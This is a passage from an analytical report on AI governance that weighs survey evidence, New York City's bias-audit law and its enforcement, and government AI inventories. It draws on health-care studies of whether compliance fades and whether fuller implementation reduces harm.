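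*The State of AI Governance 2026* (2026), from the audit firm Schellman, reports a starker contrast, announcing that 74% of enterprises say they are audit-ready for AI and that "Only 27% Actually Are". The survey covered 525 US professionals at companies with at least 500 employees and $100 million in annual revenue. Both figures come from respondents' answers, not from audits. The 74% is the share who believed they could pass an AI compliance audit, and the 27% is the share who called their own governance program fully mature. A company can pass an audit with a program it doesn't consider fully mature, so the survey doesn't show that 73% would fail. Schellman, which was the first accredited body to certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001, benefits if companies doubt that they are ready.

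The same survey contains a better sign of overconfidence. Only 57% of respondents said their company had a formal AI governance policy, but 74% expected to pass an audit, so at least 17% of respondents expected to pass without such a policy. They would have trouble with ISO/IEC 42001, which requires one, although they may have had a less demanding audit in mind.

ISACA's *Global survey of 3,400+ digital trust professionals reveals gaps in policy* (2026) found that 38% of organizations had a formal, comprehensive AI policy, up from 28% in 2025. ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors and security specialists, sells AI training and credentials, so it too benefits from evidence that organizations are unprepared.

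| Survey (2026) | Have a policy or framework | Rate their program highly |
|---|---|---|
| American Arbitration Association | 87% have "some form" of AI governance | 22% say it operates effectively |
| Schellman | 57% have a formal governance policy | 27% call it fully mature |
| ISACA | 38% have a formal, comprehensive policy | No comparable figure |

The estimates of adoption range from 38% to 87%. This seems to be largely because the surveys used different thresholds for adoption and reached different kinds of organization. The two estimates of how many programs work well are closer, but that may be a coincidence, since "effective" and "fully mature" are different standards and each respondent decided what the terms meant.

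ISACA's most useful finding is that 56% of its respondents didn't know how long it would take to halt an AI system after a security incident, and 39% didn't know whether their organization had a documented process for shutting down or overriding AI. Their organizations may still be able to do so, and a privacy specialist may never need this information. But many of these respondents work in audit and security, and colleagues would probably turn to them in an emergency.

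The arbitration survey also found that only 33% of respondents had a clear escalation process for AI systems that misbehave, and that 42% handled incidents informally, case by case. All of this resembles the lender's missing switch-off procedure. Concern for appearance, a lack of authority or a skipped core step could each explain it.

### Do the surveys rule out a lack of means?

The American Arbitration Association argues that a lack of resources is not why organizations fail to put governance into practice. It asked respondents what most separates organizations with effective AI governance from those that struggle. Only 6% picked adequate resources, the lowest share for any option, while 68% picked strong collaboration among legal, technical and business teams.

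This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the question was about differences between organizations. If nearly all of them are short of skilled staff, staffing won't explain why some do better than others, even though all of them would do better with more staff. Senior leaders, who set the budgets, may also be reluctant to name money as the problem. Collaboration also takes up staff time, which costs money.

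*Global Survey Reveals Growing AI Adoption Gap* (2026), from the accounting bodies AICPA and CIMA with North Carolina State University, reports different results from more direct questions about readiness. It covers 1,735 executives surveyed in fall 2025. Only 24% to 27% said they had adequate AI-skilled talent, IT systems or preparation for regulation. Among smaller organizations, fewer than one in five said they had the talent or systems they needed. These answers support the view that deployers lack the means to carry out frameworks, as does Deng and colleagues' review of practitioner studies. However, the accounting bodies also sell training, so they may benefit from reporting a skills shortage.

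The two surveys conflict less if "means" includes authority and information as well as money. In the arbitration survey, IT teams contributed to AI governance decisions at 80% of organizations, but legal and compliance teams did so at only 35%. A lawyer at a drug company said digital colleagues often got "70% of the way" through planning a new system before involving the legal team. A bigger budget wouldn't fix that problem, which resembles the one Simons and Broniatowski's simulated system owners had.

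Organizations that use AI more also report better governance. Among those with extensive deployment, 63% had a clear escalation process, compared with 3% of those with limited deployment. That fits Tian's argument that organizations learn to govern AI by using it. But heavy users may also be richer, and a company with one pilot project may not have needed an escalation process yet.

The arbitration survey also asked at which stages organizations apply their governance.

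| Stage | Organizations that apply governance |
|---|---|
| Development and testing | 72% |
| Readiness to deploy | 37% |
| Monitoring after deployment | 44% |
| Retirement | 4% |

The association describes this as a collapse later in a system's life. But the figures compare different stages at one moment, so they can't show whether any organization's practice declined. For a company that buys its AI, the middle rows matter most, since the vendor does much of the development. Most respondents didn't report governing either the decision to deploy or the monitoring that follows, and both are among the seven NIST outcomes that look like candidates for core steps. This is the strongest survey evidence for the fidelity camp, although it doesn't show why organizations leave these steps out.

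### Whether hospitals test the tools they buy

Surveys of hospitals are more useful than questions about maturity because they cover a specific task, running a model on the hospital's own data to check how well it works there. A model that predicts which patients will deteriorate may work well at the hospitals where its developer tested it and poorly at another with different patients or record-keeping.

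*Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues, 2025) analyzed answers to the American Hospital Association's 2023 survey. It found that 65% of hospitals used AI or predictive models, and 79% of those got models from the company that supplied their electronic health records. Among hospitals that used models, 61% had tested them for accuracy on their own data, but only 44% had tested them for bias.

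A federal brief on the following year's survey, *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023–2024* (2025), gives higher figures, with roughly four in five hospitals evaluating models for accuracy and three in four for bias. Part of the difference may come from how each analysis counts hospitals that test only some of their models, so it is not a reliable measure of one year's progress.

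These are still self-reports, and a hospital could answer "yes" after a careful study of thousands of patients or a few hours of work in a spreadsheet. But Nong and colleagues also found that hospitals were more likely to test locally if they had high operating margins, belonged to a larger health system, or built their own models. Richer hospitals have no obvious reason to care less about appearance, so this pattern suggests that a lack of means explains the missing tests better than concern for appearance does. The gap between accuracy and bias testing is harder to interpret. Bias tests require reliable data on patients' race and other characteristics, and enough patients in each group, but a hospital may also want to avoid producing a result that a lawyer could use against it.

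### What companies publish about themselves

The Thomson Reuters Foundation's AI Company Data Initiative collects what companies disclose about AI. Fowler (2026), in *New data reveals AI governance gap between policy and practice*, describes its findings for 1,000 companies in 13 sectors. Just under half (48%) disclosed an AI strategy or guidelines. Of those, 76% reported that management oversees AI, but only 41% made their AI policy accessible to employees or required them to acknowledge it. As a share of all 1,000 companies:

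0.48 × 0.76 ≈ 36% report management oversight

0.48 × 0.41 ≈ 20% report sharing the policy with staff or requiring acknowledgment

Sending employees a policy costs very little, so a lack of money doesn't explain the second figure well. The figure seems to fit the appearance view better, in which companies describe senior oversight to investors and neglect the people who do the work. But companies have little reason to announce that they emailed their staff a policy, and many may have done so without mentioning it.

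The AI Company Data Initiative's *Responsible AI in practice* covers a larger set of disclosures, from 2,972 companies, and reports that only 13% align their AI strategy with a formal framework. This raises a difficulty for the appearance view, since we might expect more companies to publicize their frameworks if they adopted them mainly to impress outsiders. Perhaps few have adopted a formal framework, or perhaps they name it only in private, when a customer such as the lender's furniture chain asks. Either way, public claims to follow NIST or ISO/IEC 42001 are much less common than the 87% in the arbitration survey might suggest.

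### New York City's missing bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144 lets researchers compare specific legal duties with what employers visibly do. Since July 2023, an employer that uses certain automated tools for hiring or promotion has had to get an independent bias audit every year, post a summary of the audit on its website, and notify applicants that it uses the tool.

The audit centers on the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by that of the most-selected group. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's impact ratio is 0.40 ÷ 0.50 = 0.8. US regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. The city's law requires employers to publish the ratios but doesn't set a minimum.

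For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched for audit reports and notices from 391 employers in the fall of 2023, as if they were applying for jobs. They spent up to 30 minutes on each employer. The final count was 18 audit reports and 13 notices, and only 11 employers had posted both. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city, 14 had posted an audit report.

The study explains why its findings don't establish that about 95% of employers broke the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers with identical software can therefore have different duties, and each decides for itself whether the law applies.

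An employer with no posted documents may not be using such a tool, may have decided that its tool falls outside the law, may notify applicants by email, or may have posted the documents somewhere the students didn't look. But it may also not know about the law, still be looking for an auditor, or have paid for an audit and kept the results private. The study calls this situation "null compliance", meaning that an outsider can count the employers who comply but not those who don't. When the researchers wrote to employers, 26 replied, and 23 of them said the law didn't apply to them.

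A later search found more audits but did not solve this problem. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) searched for hundreds of hours and found 44 reports containing 116 separate audits, published up to early November 2024. The reports covered about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, although an industry report found that over 98% of the Fortune 500 use software to track applicants. Much of that software uses AI, but how much of it falls under the law is unknown.

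Gerchick and colleagues found 25 reports for 2023 but 2024 successors for only 13 of them. The 12 missing reports aren't necessarily violations, because some of those employers may have stopped using the tool or moved the report.

Employers have a financial reason to keep a bad result private. The city can fine them up to $1,500 a day for a violation, or $547,500 a year, but a discrimination lawsuit could cost much more. In the 2024 study, only 9 of 386 published impact ratios were below 0.8. Audit firms had told another group of researchers that many tools, perhaps most, would fall below that level, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Of the larger set of audits that Gerchick and colleagues collected, 53% included at least one ratio below 0.8, so employers don't hide every unfavorable number.

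The appearance view only partly explains this behavior. Posting an audit is one of the most visible governance steps an employer can take, yet few did it. But Meyer and Rowan also expected organizations to avoid collecting or revealing data on their results, which is what an employer does when it hides its audit. A lack of means is a weaker explanation for employers that have already paid for an audit, though it may apply to those that are still looking for an auditor or can't get the data from their vendor.

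### Audits that say little about the employer

Even when an employer posts an audit, readers may learn little about how it uses its tool. Employers can pool their data with other companies' data from the same vendor, and Gerchick and colleagues often couldn't tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted the report. The law also allows test data when there is too little real data. About 16% of the reports used test data, and some auditors generated applicants' scores with a random-number function. An audit based on random scores meets the annual deadline but can't detect bias in the real tool.

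Missing information about applicants is a more common problem. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown, and auditors leave those people out of the calculation. Suppose a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, and another 40 applicants didn't give their sex. The published impact ratio for women is 0.45 ÷ 0.50 = 0.9, which looks fine. If all 40 were women, the possible range is much wider:

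- if the tool rejected all 40, the women's rate is 45/140 = 0.32 and the ratio is 0.64
- if it advanced all 40, their rate is 85/140 = 0.61 and the ratio is 1.21.

Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the published audits that disclosed how many applicants had missing data. They found that 70% of the impact ratios could be below 0.8 in the worst case. They accept that the applicants with missing data are unlikely to all belong to one group. If those applicants instead resemble the others, the share falls to 28%.

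These audits are some of the clearest examples of means-ends decoupling in AI governance. The employer hires an auditor, the auditor calculates the ratios, and the employer posts them, but nobody learns whether the tool treats applicants fairly. The fidelity camp could reasonably object that a test on random numbers was never the intended program. But the law itself permits pooled data and incomplete records, so fixing those problems would require changing the requirement rather than following it more strictly.

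### What inspectors found when they checked the enforcer

New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces Local Law 144. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the auditors called enforcement "ineffective". When the auditors phoned the city's hotline with test complaints about hiring tools, 75% of the calls never reached the department.

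The department had also reviewed the audits of 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems, which shows how much a compliance rate can depend on the inspector. One company can have several problems, so this doesn't mean that 17 of the 32 broke the law. But all 32 had published an audit, so they were probably more careful than average.

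The department had a formal workbook for such reviews and could have asked the city's technology office for help, but it did neither. According to Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, the department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources explained its reliance on complaints. It agreed to adopt ten of the 13 recommendations fully and one in part. It declined to study why it receives so few complaints, or to create a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about. (Timko and Schmidt's firm sells bias audits, so it would benefit from stricter enforcement.)

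The department's explanation is plausible for investigations, which take time, but less so for the unused workbook. A regulator that doesn't follow its own procedure has much the same problem as the lender, and it also gives the lender one less reason to improve. Enforcement may soon change. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department now has a more aggressive commissioner, a larger budget and staff, and a new research and analytics division, and that algorithmic decision-making is one of its priorities.

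### Governments that inspect their own AI

Government agencies also deploy AI, and they usually have to disclose more than companies do. The main rules for US federal agencies come from memorandum M-25-21, which the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued in April 2025. The rules are strictest for "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such a system before deployment, assess its impact, monitor it, train its operators, and provide human oversight and a way to appeal. They had until April 2026 to comply or stop using the system.

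The memorandum replaced a 2024 version, keeping inventories, human oversight and appeals but dropping the duties to notify people and let them opt out (Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues, 2026, *Between Niti and Nyaya*). People who don't know that AI influenced a decision are less likely to use their right to appeal, so an agency could carry out all its remaining duties and still see few complaints.

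An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement for a particular system, but must justify the waiver in writing, and the agency must track it and report it to OMB. This creates a record of who decided to skip the requirement and when, which the lender lacks for its missing second readings. An agency that reports several waivers may be following the rules more closely than one that reports none and skips the tests without waivers.

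The inventories that agencies publish, including the one dos Santos and Mosconi analyzed, are self-reports. Outsiders also have difficulty checking whether agencies comply. Gaikwad and colleagues cite a review of public records that could verify compliance with fewer than 40% of 45 earlier federal AI requirements. Like New York's employers, agencies may have met some of the others without leaving public evidence.

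In 2023 the State Comptroller found "incomplete and ad hoc approaches" to AI governance at a sample of New York City agencies, including the police and education departments. Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026) reports that by April 2026 the city had only partly carried out the Comptroller's recommendations. It had defined AI, published preliminary guidance on generative AI, set up a steering committee and started a process for assessing risks. But it had no complete AI inventory, no consistent citywide standards and no formal process for public complaints. Risk assessments were sometimes voluntary, and the city relied on agencies to report their own tools.

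The city had mostly finished the tasks that a central office can do alone, such as writing definitions and convening a committee. The unfinished tasks either require dozens of agencies to cooperate or would give the public a way to object. The appearance view would predict this pattern, because committees and guidance are easy to show. A lack of means would also explain it, because a central office that can't compel agencies to report will struggle to build an inventory. The city has since allocated six positions to a new Office of Algorithmic Accountability, which was due to open by June. If the office gets the authority to demand answers and the inventory still doesn't improve, a lack of means will be a less convincing explanation.

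For *Focus on AI in central government* (2024), the Netherlands Court of Audit surveyed 70 public organizations, which reported 433 AI systems. The organizations had not assessed the risks of more than half of these systems, and only 5% appeared in the public algorithm register. These answers are self-reported, but they are probably more reliable than answers to a vendor's survey because the national auditor can check them.

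An earlier study by the court, *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022), went deeper by testing individual algorithms against a set of basic requirements. Three of the nine met them all. Nine hand-picked cases can't give a national failure rate, and some of the algorithms were simpler than today's AI, but the auditors could see what had gone wrong in each case. The police had not checked for bias in a system that predicts where crime will occur. Two other bodies had outsourced the development and management of their algorithms without agreeing with the supplier on who was responsible for what. Outsourcing left them short of information and control, as the lack-of-means view predicts, but they could have set out those responsibilities in the contract.

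## Does practice fade after a good start?

Most evidence on AI deployers comes from questioning or observing them once, so it can't show whether a missing step lapsed or never began. Showing that a practice has decayed requires measuring it in the same organization at least twice, using the same method.

Health researchers have done this more often, though less than one might expect. *The sustainability of new programs and innovations* (Wiltsey Stirman, Kimberly and colleagues, 2012) reviewed 125 studies of what happened to programs, mostly in health, after the initial push to introduce them. Most of the studies measured the program only once, and about half relied on self-reports. Organizations more often kept part of a program than all of it. Where independent observers scored individual staff, fewer than half of the staff were still delivering the program at a high level.

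A low score two years after launch doesn't show a decline unless the same people once scored well. Of the 125 studies, 56 reported how delivery had changed since the initial effort ended. It had fallen in 19, risen in 17 and stayed about the same in 3. In the other 17, some parts rose while others fell. So the common assumption that programs fade once support ends fits only about a third of these 56 studies. Almost none of the 125 recorded why staff had dropped or changed anything.

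### One antibiotic rule in two places

Surgeons give antibiotics before an operation to prevent infection. Continuing them after the wound is closed adds no protection and can damage the kidneys. In 2005, US veterans' hospitals joined a program that published how often they followed rules on these drugs, including one to stop them within 48 hours of heart surgery. Compliance rose above 95%. Branch-Elliman, Elwy and colleagues (2022) report in *Assessing the sustainability of compliance with surgical site infection prophylaxis* that the program ended in 2015 because trained reviewers had to read the records by hand, which was expensive and was expected to bring little further improvement. They planned to test whether compliance fell after the program ended.

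In heart surgery, compliance with standards for preventive antibiotics hardly declined. Mull, Golenbock and colleagues (2026), in *Compliance with Surgical Care Improvement Project (SCIP) Antimicrobial Prophylaxis Metrics*, replaced manual review with an algorithm that searched electronic records, and applied it to operations at 39 hospitals. Compliance stayed at about 98% from 2011 to 2019, except for a slight dip in the year reporting ended. It was also steady at most individual hospitals.

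Practice did fade at a teaching hospital in Charleroi, Belgium. For 15 weeks in 2017, a pharmacist visited doctors and, before each patient's surgery, delivered a kit with the recommended antibiotics and written advice. Pardo, Ntabaza and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of collaborative physician-pharmacist stewardship strategies on prophylactic antibiotic practices*, checked seven aspects of antibiotic practice against the hospital's guidelines in the same weeks of each year. All seven improved in 2017, but five had fallen significantly a year later, after the visits and kits stopped.

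| Operations that followed the guideline on | 2016, before | 2017, with pharmacist | 2018, after | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of drug | 83% | 97% | 90% | 88% |
| Dose | 82% | 97% | 90% | 83% |
| Timing before surgery | 77% | 92% | 79% | 80% |
| Number of doses | 43% | 75% | 54% | 56% |
| When to stop | 84% | 97% | 85% | 91% |

Practice dropped within a year and then more or less settled, still slightly above where it had started. Each year's sample had only 116 to 152 operations, so differences of a few points may be chance. In late 2018 the hospital introduced software that recommended the right drugs, but using it was optional and doctors had to type in the patient's details themselves. The software brought no significant improvement.

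Charleroi's guideline, in the last row, was nearly the same as the veterans' hospitals' rule. It was to stop within 24 hours, or 48 after heart valve replacement. The veterans' hospitals kept to their rule for years after the program ended, while Charleroi lost 12 of the 13 points it had gained. The content of the rule therefore can't explain much of the difference.

One plausible explanation is that the pharmacist was doing part of the work, so that part stopped when the kits did. The veterans' hospitals had about ten years to build the rule into local policies and order sets, the standard lists of drugs and instructions that doctors select for an operation. Branch-Elliman and colleagues mention both as possible influences and planned to interview staff about what had helped, but Mull and colleagues did not test any causes.

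### When payments stop

From 2004, the UK paid general practices for meeting targets on the care of long-term illnesses, and at first these payments made up 20% to 25% of a practice's income. In 2014 the payments for some targets ended, so family doctors lost money as well as attention for meeting them. *Quality of Care in the United Kingdom after Removal of Financial Incentives* (Minchin, Roland and colleagues, 2018) tracked 12 of those targets, and 6 that still earned money, at 2,819 English practices. Performance fell on all 12 in the first year and barely changed on the other 6.

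Recorded lifestyle advice for patients with high blood pressure fell the most, by 62 percentage points. Many doctors may have kept giving the advice and just stopped recording it. But thyroid tests for patients with an underactive thyroid also fell, by 12 points. Test results enter the record automatically, so some care probably did stop.

The two are easier to separate in Scotland, which abolished the whole scheme in 2016 while England kept it. *Estimated impact from the withdrawal of primary care financial incentives* (Morales, Minchin and colleagues, 2023) compared the countries three years later. Relative to England, Scottish practices had fallen by 40 percentage points on care plans for people with serious mental illness and by 23 on foot checks for people with diabetes. Doctors recorded both by ticking a box. There was no significant difference in flu vaccination or in the use of drugs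 to prevent blood clots in heart patients. Practices issue almost all prescriptions electronically, so those drugs are recorded even if nobody remembers to tick a box. Morales and colleagues concluded that actual care had probably worsened only a little.

The same doubt applies to the lender's count of second readings. If its underwriters had kept rereading files but stopped filling in the spreadsheet, the November figure would still have been zero.

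The timing of the fall also suggests its cause. *Effect of UK Quality and Outcomes Framework pay-for-performance programme* (Ho, Mercer and colleagues, 2025) combined results for 31 targets that no longer carried payments. The median target was 10.7 points below its expected level after one year and 12.8 points below after three. Most of the loss came in the first year, which looks more like a response to a changed incentive than like gradual forgetting. The lender's readings fell month by month, which suggests that reviewers moved to the backlog a few at a time. A manager who saw either pattern early enough could ask what had changed that month.

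### What might hold a practice in place

The best evidence is for feedback. *The impact of removing financial incentives and/or audit and feedback* (Hocking, Wood and colleagues, 2022) reports a trial in Australian clinics that had raised their annual rate of chlamydia testing among young patients from about 8% to 20%. Doctors there had received a small payment for each test, and a researcher had visited every quarter to review their results with them. The trial randomly assigned 59 clinics to lose the payments, the feedback, both or neither.

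Two years later, clinics that had lost feedback were testing 11.6% of young patients, compared with 14.5% at clinics that had kept it. After adjusting for differences between the clinics, losing feedback lowered the testing rate by 2.6 percentage points. Losing the payments made no clear difference, but they were only 5 to 8 Australian dollars a test and mattered far less to a clinic's income than the British payments did.

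Testing also fell in the clinics that kept all their support, which is some of the clearest evidence that a practice can fade without losing support. Hocking and colleagues suggest that testing had never become routine, or that staff who understood its purpose had left, but they did not investigate either explanation. Pardo and colleagues mention the high turnover of trainee doctors but did not measure its effect.

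Hand washing in hospitals also faded, although staff repeat it so often that habit might be expected to protect it. Staats, Dai and colleagues, in *Motivating Process Compliance Through Individual Electronic Monitoring*, studied 71 hospital units where a radio-based system tracked whether each caregiver washed. Compliance rose sharply, then gradually declined while the tracking continued. In units that turned the tracking off, compliance fell below its original level. Washington University in St. Louis' *What studying hand-washing is teaching about compliance* reports that the decline began after about two years. The researchers suspected that monitoring had replaced the staff's own motivation, but they had no data on that.

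A hospital can also design a practice so that it doesn't depend on anyone's memory. In 2016, a Detroit hospital's laboratory changed a stock phrase in its reports on samples from patients' airways. The new wording stated that two dangerous kinds of bacteria were absent, which prompted doctors to stop the antibiotics aimed at them. *The long-term sustainability of a respiratory culture nudge* (Kaur, Hutton and colleagues, 2022) reports that doctors stopped or narrowed at least one of these drugs for 73% of patients soon after the change and for 86% two years later, although the hospital had provided no more training. New national guidelines and a separate pharmacist program may account for some of the rise.

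The effort a task takes may also matter. In the British data, tasks that usually need a separate appointment, such as foot checks, were a median of 46 points below their expected level three years after payments ended. Treatments were only 3 points below. But doctors also tend to record the harder tasks by hand, so some of the larger drop may be care that was given but not recorded.

| Possible explanation | Evidence for it | Did a study test it? |
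|---|---|---|
| Feedback | Testing fell further in clinics that lost it | Yes, in a randomized trial |
| Default orders and automatic prompts | The laboratory's comment still worked after two years | Not against a group without the prompt |
| Effort per use | Time-consuming tasks fell most in Britain | Only indirectly |
| Habit | Hand washing fell when monitoring stopped | No |
| Staff turnover | Researchers in Belgium and Australia suggest it | No |

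Default orders need better testing. In *Order sets paired with facilitation training to effectively reduce postoperative surgical prophylaxis*, McKay, McGovern and colleagues (2025) ran a trial in nine children's hospitals that compared new order sets alone with new order sets plus a workshop. The trial was designed to test whether the workshop helped, not whether the defaults kept practice from slipping.

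Evidence on whether the effects of training last is mixed. A one-hour session on antibiotics for Australian family doctors had lost some of its effect a year later, according to *Is Education Alone Enough to Sustain Improvements of Antimicrobial Stewardship* (2023). *Long-term outcomes of an educational intervention to reduce antibiotic prescribing* (2019) reports that a broader program in rural China, which added guidelines and peer-review meetings, kept its gains in one county for 12 months after the trial's activities ended.

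Some parts of a program also need continuing supplies. In *Sustainability capacity and health worker normalisation*, Katende, Nalweyiso and colleagues (2023) returned to Ugandan clinics four years after a successful trial on diabetes and high blood pressure. Staff knowledge and the quality of care had held up well, but stocks of essential drugs had declined. An AI deployer might similarly keep its trained reviewers but lose the budget for the tools they use.

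The lender had little in place to keep the second readings going. The loan software didn't prompt reviewers to do them, and nobody sent the team a monthly result. The lender could have had the software choose 50 files on the first of each month and put them in a reviewer's queue. That might have kept reviewers from forgetting, but it wouldn't have protected their time when the backlog arrived.

### What is known about AI deployers over time

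No published study seems to have followed a group of AI deployers and checked at regular intervals whether they still carried out the same framework step. This is partly because the frameworks, and much of the AI they cover, are recent.

A few existing sources come close to showing whether practice fades. New York's missing follow-up audits would be strong evidence that it does if employers had to report when they stopped using a tool. Without that requirement, a missing audit may mean only that the employer dropped the tool. The repeated interviews that Deng and colleagues describe recorded practitioners' opinions, not what they did, and ISACA's yearly figures on AI policies measure adoption rather than later practice.

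Repeated surveys of hospitals look more promising, but an overall percentage can hide decay when new organizations keep joining. Suppose 1,000 hospitals use predictive models and 600 of them test the models on their own data. A year later, 120 of the 600 have stopped testing, while another 300 hospitals have bought their first model and tested it on arrival:

(600 − 120 + 300) ÷ (1,000 + 300) = 780 ÷ 1,300 = 60%

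The share is still 60%, although one in five of the hospitals that originally tested has stopped. A researcher could see this only by linking each hospital's answers from one year to the next, and would still be relying on self-reports.

The medical studies therefore give reason to expect some fading in AI oversight, particularly of steps that take time and produce no feedback. They don't establish a rate, because even among hospital antibiotic programs the results ranged from no lasting decline to the loss of nearly the whole gain.

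### Practices that go out of date

Steady compliance with the antibiotic rule was a reasonable sign of steady benefit, because stopping the drugs within 48 hours meant much the same thing for a heart patient in 2019 as in 2011. Medical rules do become outdated, and the Charleroi hospital had to update its guidelines before its pharmacist could promote them. But compliance with most AI checks is a weaker sign of benefit, because a vendor can replace the model overnight, and the people using it and the cases it handles can change too. Healthcare Dive reports that health systems need to keep monitoring AI products after introducing them, because changes in their surroundings could make them perform worse.

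A practice that has become obsolete because the system changed can leave as large a gap as one that has faded. Suppose the lender's assistant makes 20 serious mistakes a month in income and debt figures, and since August has also made 30 a month in refusal letters. The monthly accuracy test can detect only the mistakes in figures, so it covers 20 of 50, or 40%. Another lender, whose assistant writes no letters, runs the same test in only two months out of five, so it also covers 40% of mistakes over time. In a compliance report that counts completed tests, the first lender would score 100% and the second 40%.

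The remedies differ and can work against each other. Prompts, default settings and automation help a practice survive busy months and departing staff, but they also make the practice easier to continue after it stops being useful. If the lender automated its accuracy test, the test would run every month without anyone having a reason to ask whether it still covered everything the assistant did. Wiltsey Stirman and colleagues warn of this in distinguishing sustainment from entrenchment, in which an established practice keeps out a better one.

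A fall in how often a test is run isn't always a bad sign. Organizations sometimes drop a practice because they have found something more effective, and a lender might sensibly run a test less often after its vendor fixes the fault the test was meant to catch. The count alone can't show whether that happened, so someone has to check what changed in the system around the time of the fall and whether anything replaced the test.

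Some checks should also stay useful longer than others. Unlike the accuracy test, the second readings don't depend on a fixed list of figures, so they would still have been useful after the vendor changed the model. However, they wouldn't have covered the letters either.

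## Does fuller implementation reduce harm?

Restarting the lender's second readings would take about 25 hours of underwriters' time a month. If the lender decides 2,000 applications a month and makes a serious mistake in 2% of them, or 40, fifty second readings would catch about one. The readings would do far more good if underwriters learned from the mistakes, or took more care because a colleague might reread the file, but that benefit would come in the other 1,950 files, which nobody rereads.

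How hard the lender should try to get back to 50 a month therefore depends on whether fuller implementation leads to fewer wrong decisions overall. If it does, the advocates of fidelity are largely right, but if not, enforcing the procedure would only replace one kind of decoupling with another, in which staff follow rules that achieve little.

### Programs for children and teenagers

Durlak and DuPre (2008), in *Implementation Matters*, reviewed research on 542 programs for young people, on subjects such as drug use, bullying and schoolwork. Five meta-analyses covered 483 of the programs, and separate studies covered the other 59. Durlak and DuPre concluded that carefully implemented programs had average effects at least two to three times as large as the rest.

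Some of the evidence for that figure is indirect. One meta-analysis of mentoring programs found an average effect size of 0.18 for programs that monitored their implementation and 0.06 for those that reported no monitoring. Both effects are small, and monitoring does not guarantee that staff do the job well.

The 59 separate studies measured delivery more directly. In 45 of them, fuller implementation was associated with significantly better results on at least half the outcomes. In eight of the other 14, delivery may have varied too little for researchers to detect a relationship.

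Programs often showed good results at about 60% implementation. Few studies reached more than 80%, and none recorded 100% for all staff. The lender did a little over 60% of its planned readings, which might be enough on this evidence, but not if benefits appear only above about 80%, as Fixsen and colleagues suggest they may. The level needed may also depend on whom a program serves. In one set of school reforms, high-risk pupils gained almost nothing at intermediate levels of implementation but a good deal at high levels.

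Fuller implementation didn't always improve outcomes either. In one study of anti-bullying programs, only two of six components were significantly related to outcomes. In a large study of welfare-to-work programs, closer monitoring of clients was associated with worse results. All three studies that measured local adaptation found that it improved outcomes, which supports the case for adaptation, though three is a small number.

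Two of the studies compared staff's own reports of delivery with observers' scores. In both, the self-reports were unrelated to any of the three outcomes, but the observers' scores were related to all three in one study and to two in the other. A bank that compared its departments' self-reported compliance with their complaint rates might likewise find no relationship, even if its framework worked.

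### Better-run organizations do both

Most of these studies compared providers that delivered a program well with providers that didn't, and the two groups probably differed in other ways. Durlak and DuPre found that good implementation depends on factors such as funding, leadership, skilled staff and a positive work climate. A school with all of these would probably get better results than its neighbors even if none of them ran a program.

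A hypothetical example shows how misleading this can be. Suppose 100 well-run lenders wrongly refuse 3% of qualified applicants and 100 badly run lenders wrongly refuse 6%. Second readings make no difference to either figure, but 80 of the well-run lenders do them and only 20 of the badly run ones. If all the lenders are the same size, the averages are:

With second readings: 0.80 × 3% + 0.20 × 6% = 3.6%

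Without second readings: 0.20 × 3% + 0.80 × 6% = 5.4%

A researcher would find a third fewer wrongful refusals at lenders that do second readings, even though the readings prevented none. The bias can also make second readings look harmful, if lenders start them because they have had many complaints.

### The surgical checklist's first results

The surgical safety checklist is a useful test because researchers measured deaths both in a closely supervised study and after a whole province adopted it.

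*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) studied the introduction of the World Health Organization's 19-item checklist at eight hospitals in cities from Seattle to Ifakara, Tanzania. Deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8% of patients, and complications from 11.0% to 7.0%. In the four hospitals in high-income countries, the drop in deaths from 0.9% to 0.6% was not statistically significant, but the drop in complications was.

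The researchers also recorded six safety steps, such as giving antibiotics on time. The share of patients who received all six rose from 34% to 57%. But one hospital did all six for 94% of patients both before and after the checklist, and its complications still fell from 11.6% to 7.0%, a drop that better performance of the measured steps can't explain.

The checklist also required team members to introduce themselves and discuss the operation. Those conversations may have helped, but the researchers couldn't measure them. Staff may also have taken more care because they knew they were being studied (the Hawthorne effect). Haynes and colleagues found that an observer's presence in the operating room didn't account for the improvement, but staff can know about a study even when no observer is present.

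### Ontario's disappointing results

From July 2010, Ontario's health ministry required hospitals to report publicly how often they used a surgical checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared operations at 101 hospitals during three months before and three months after they introduced the checklist.

| | Eight-hospital study | Ontario |
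|---|---|---|
| Patients or operations, before and after | 3,733 and 3,955 | 109,341 and 106,370 |
| Deaths | 1.5% to 0.8% | 0.71% to 0.65% |
| Complications | 11.0% to 7.0% | 3.86% to 3.82% |
| Outpatient operations | About 10% | About 61% |
| Support for staff | A local leader, training and a visit from the researchers | Guidance materials, but no required team training |

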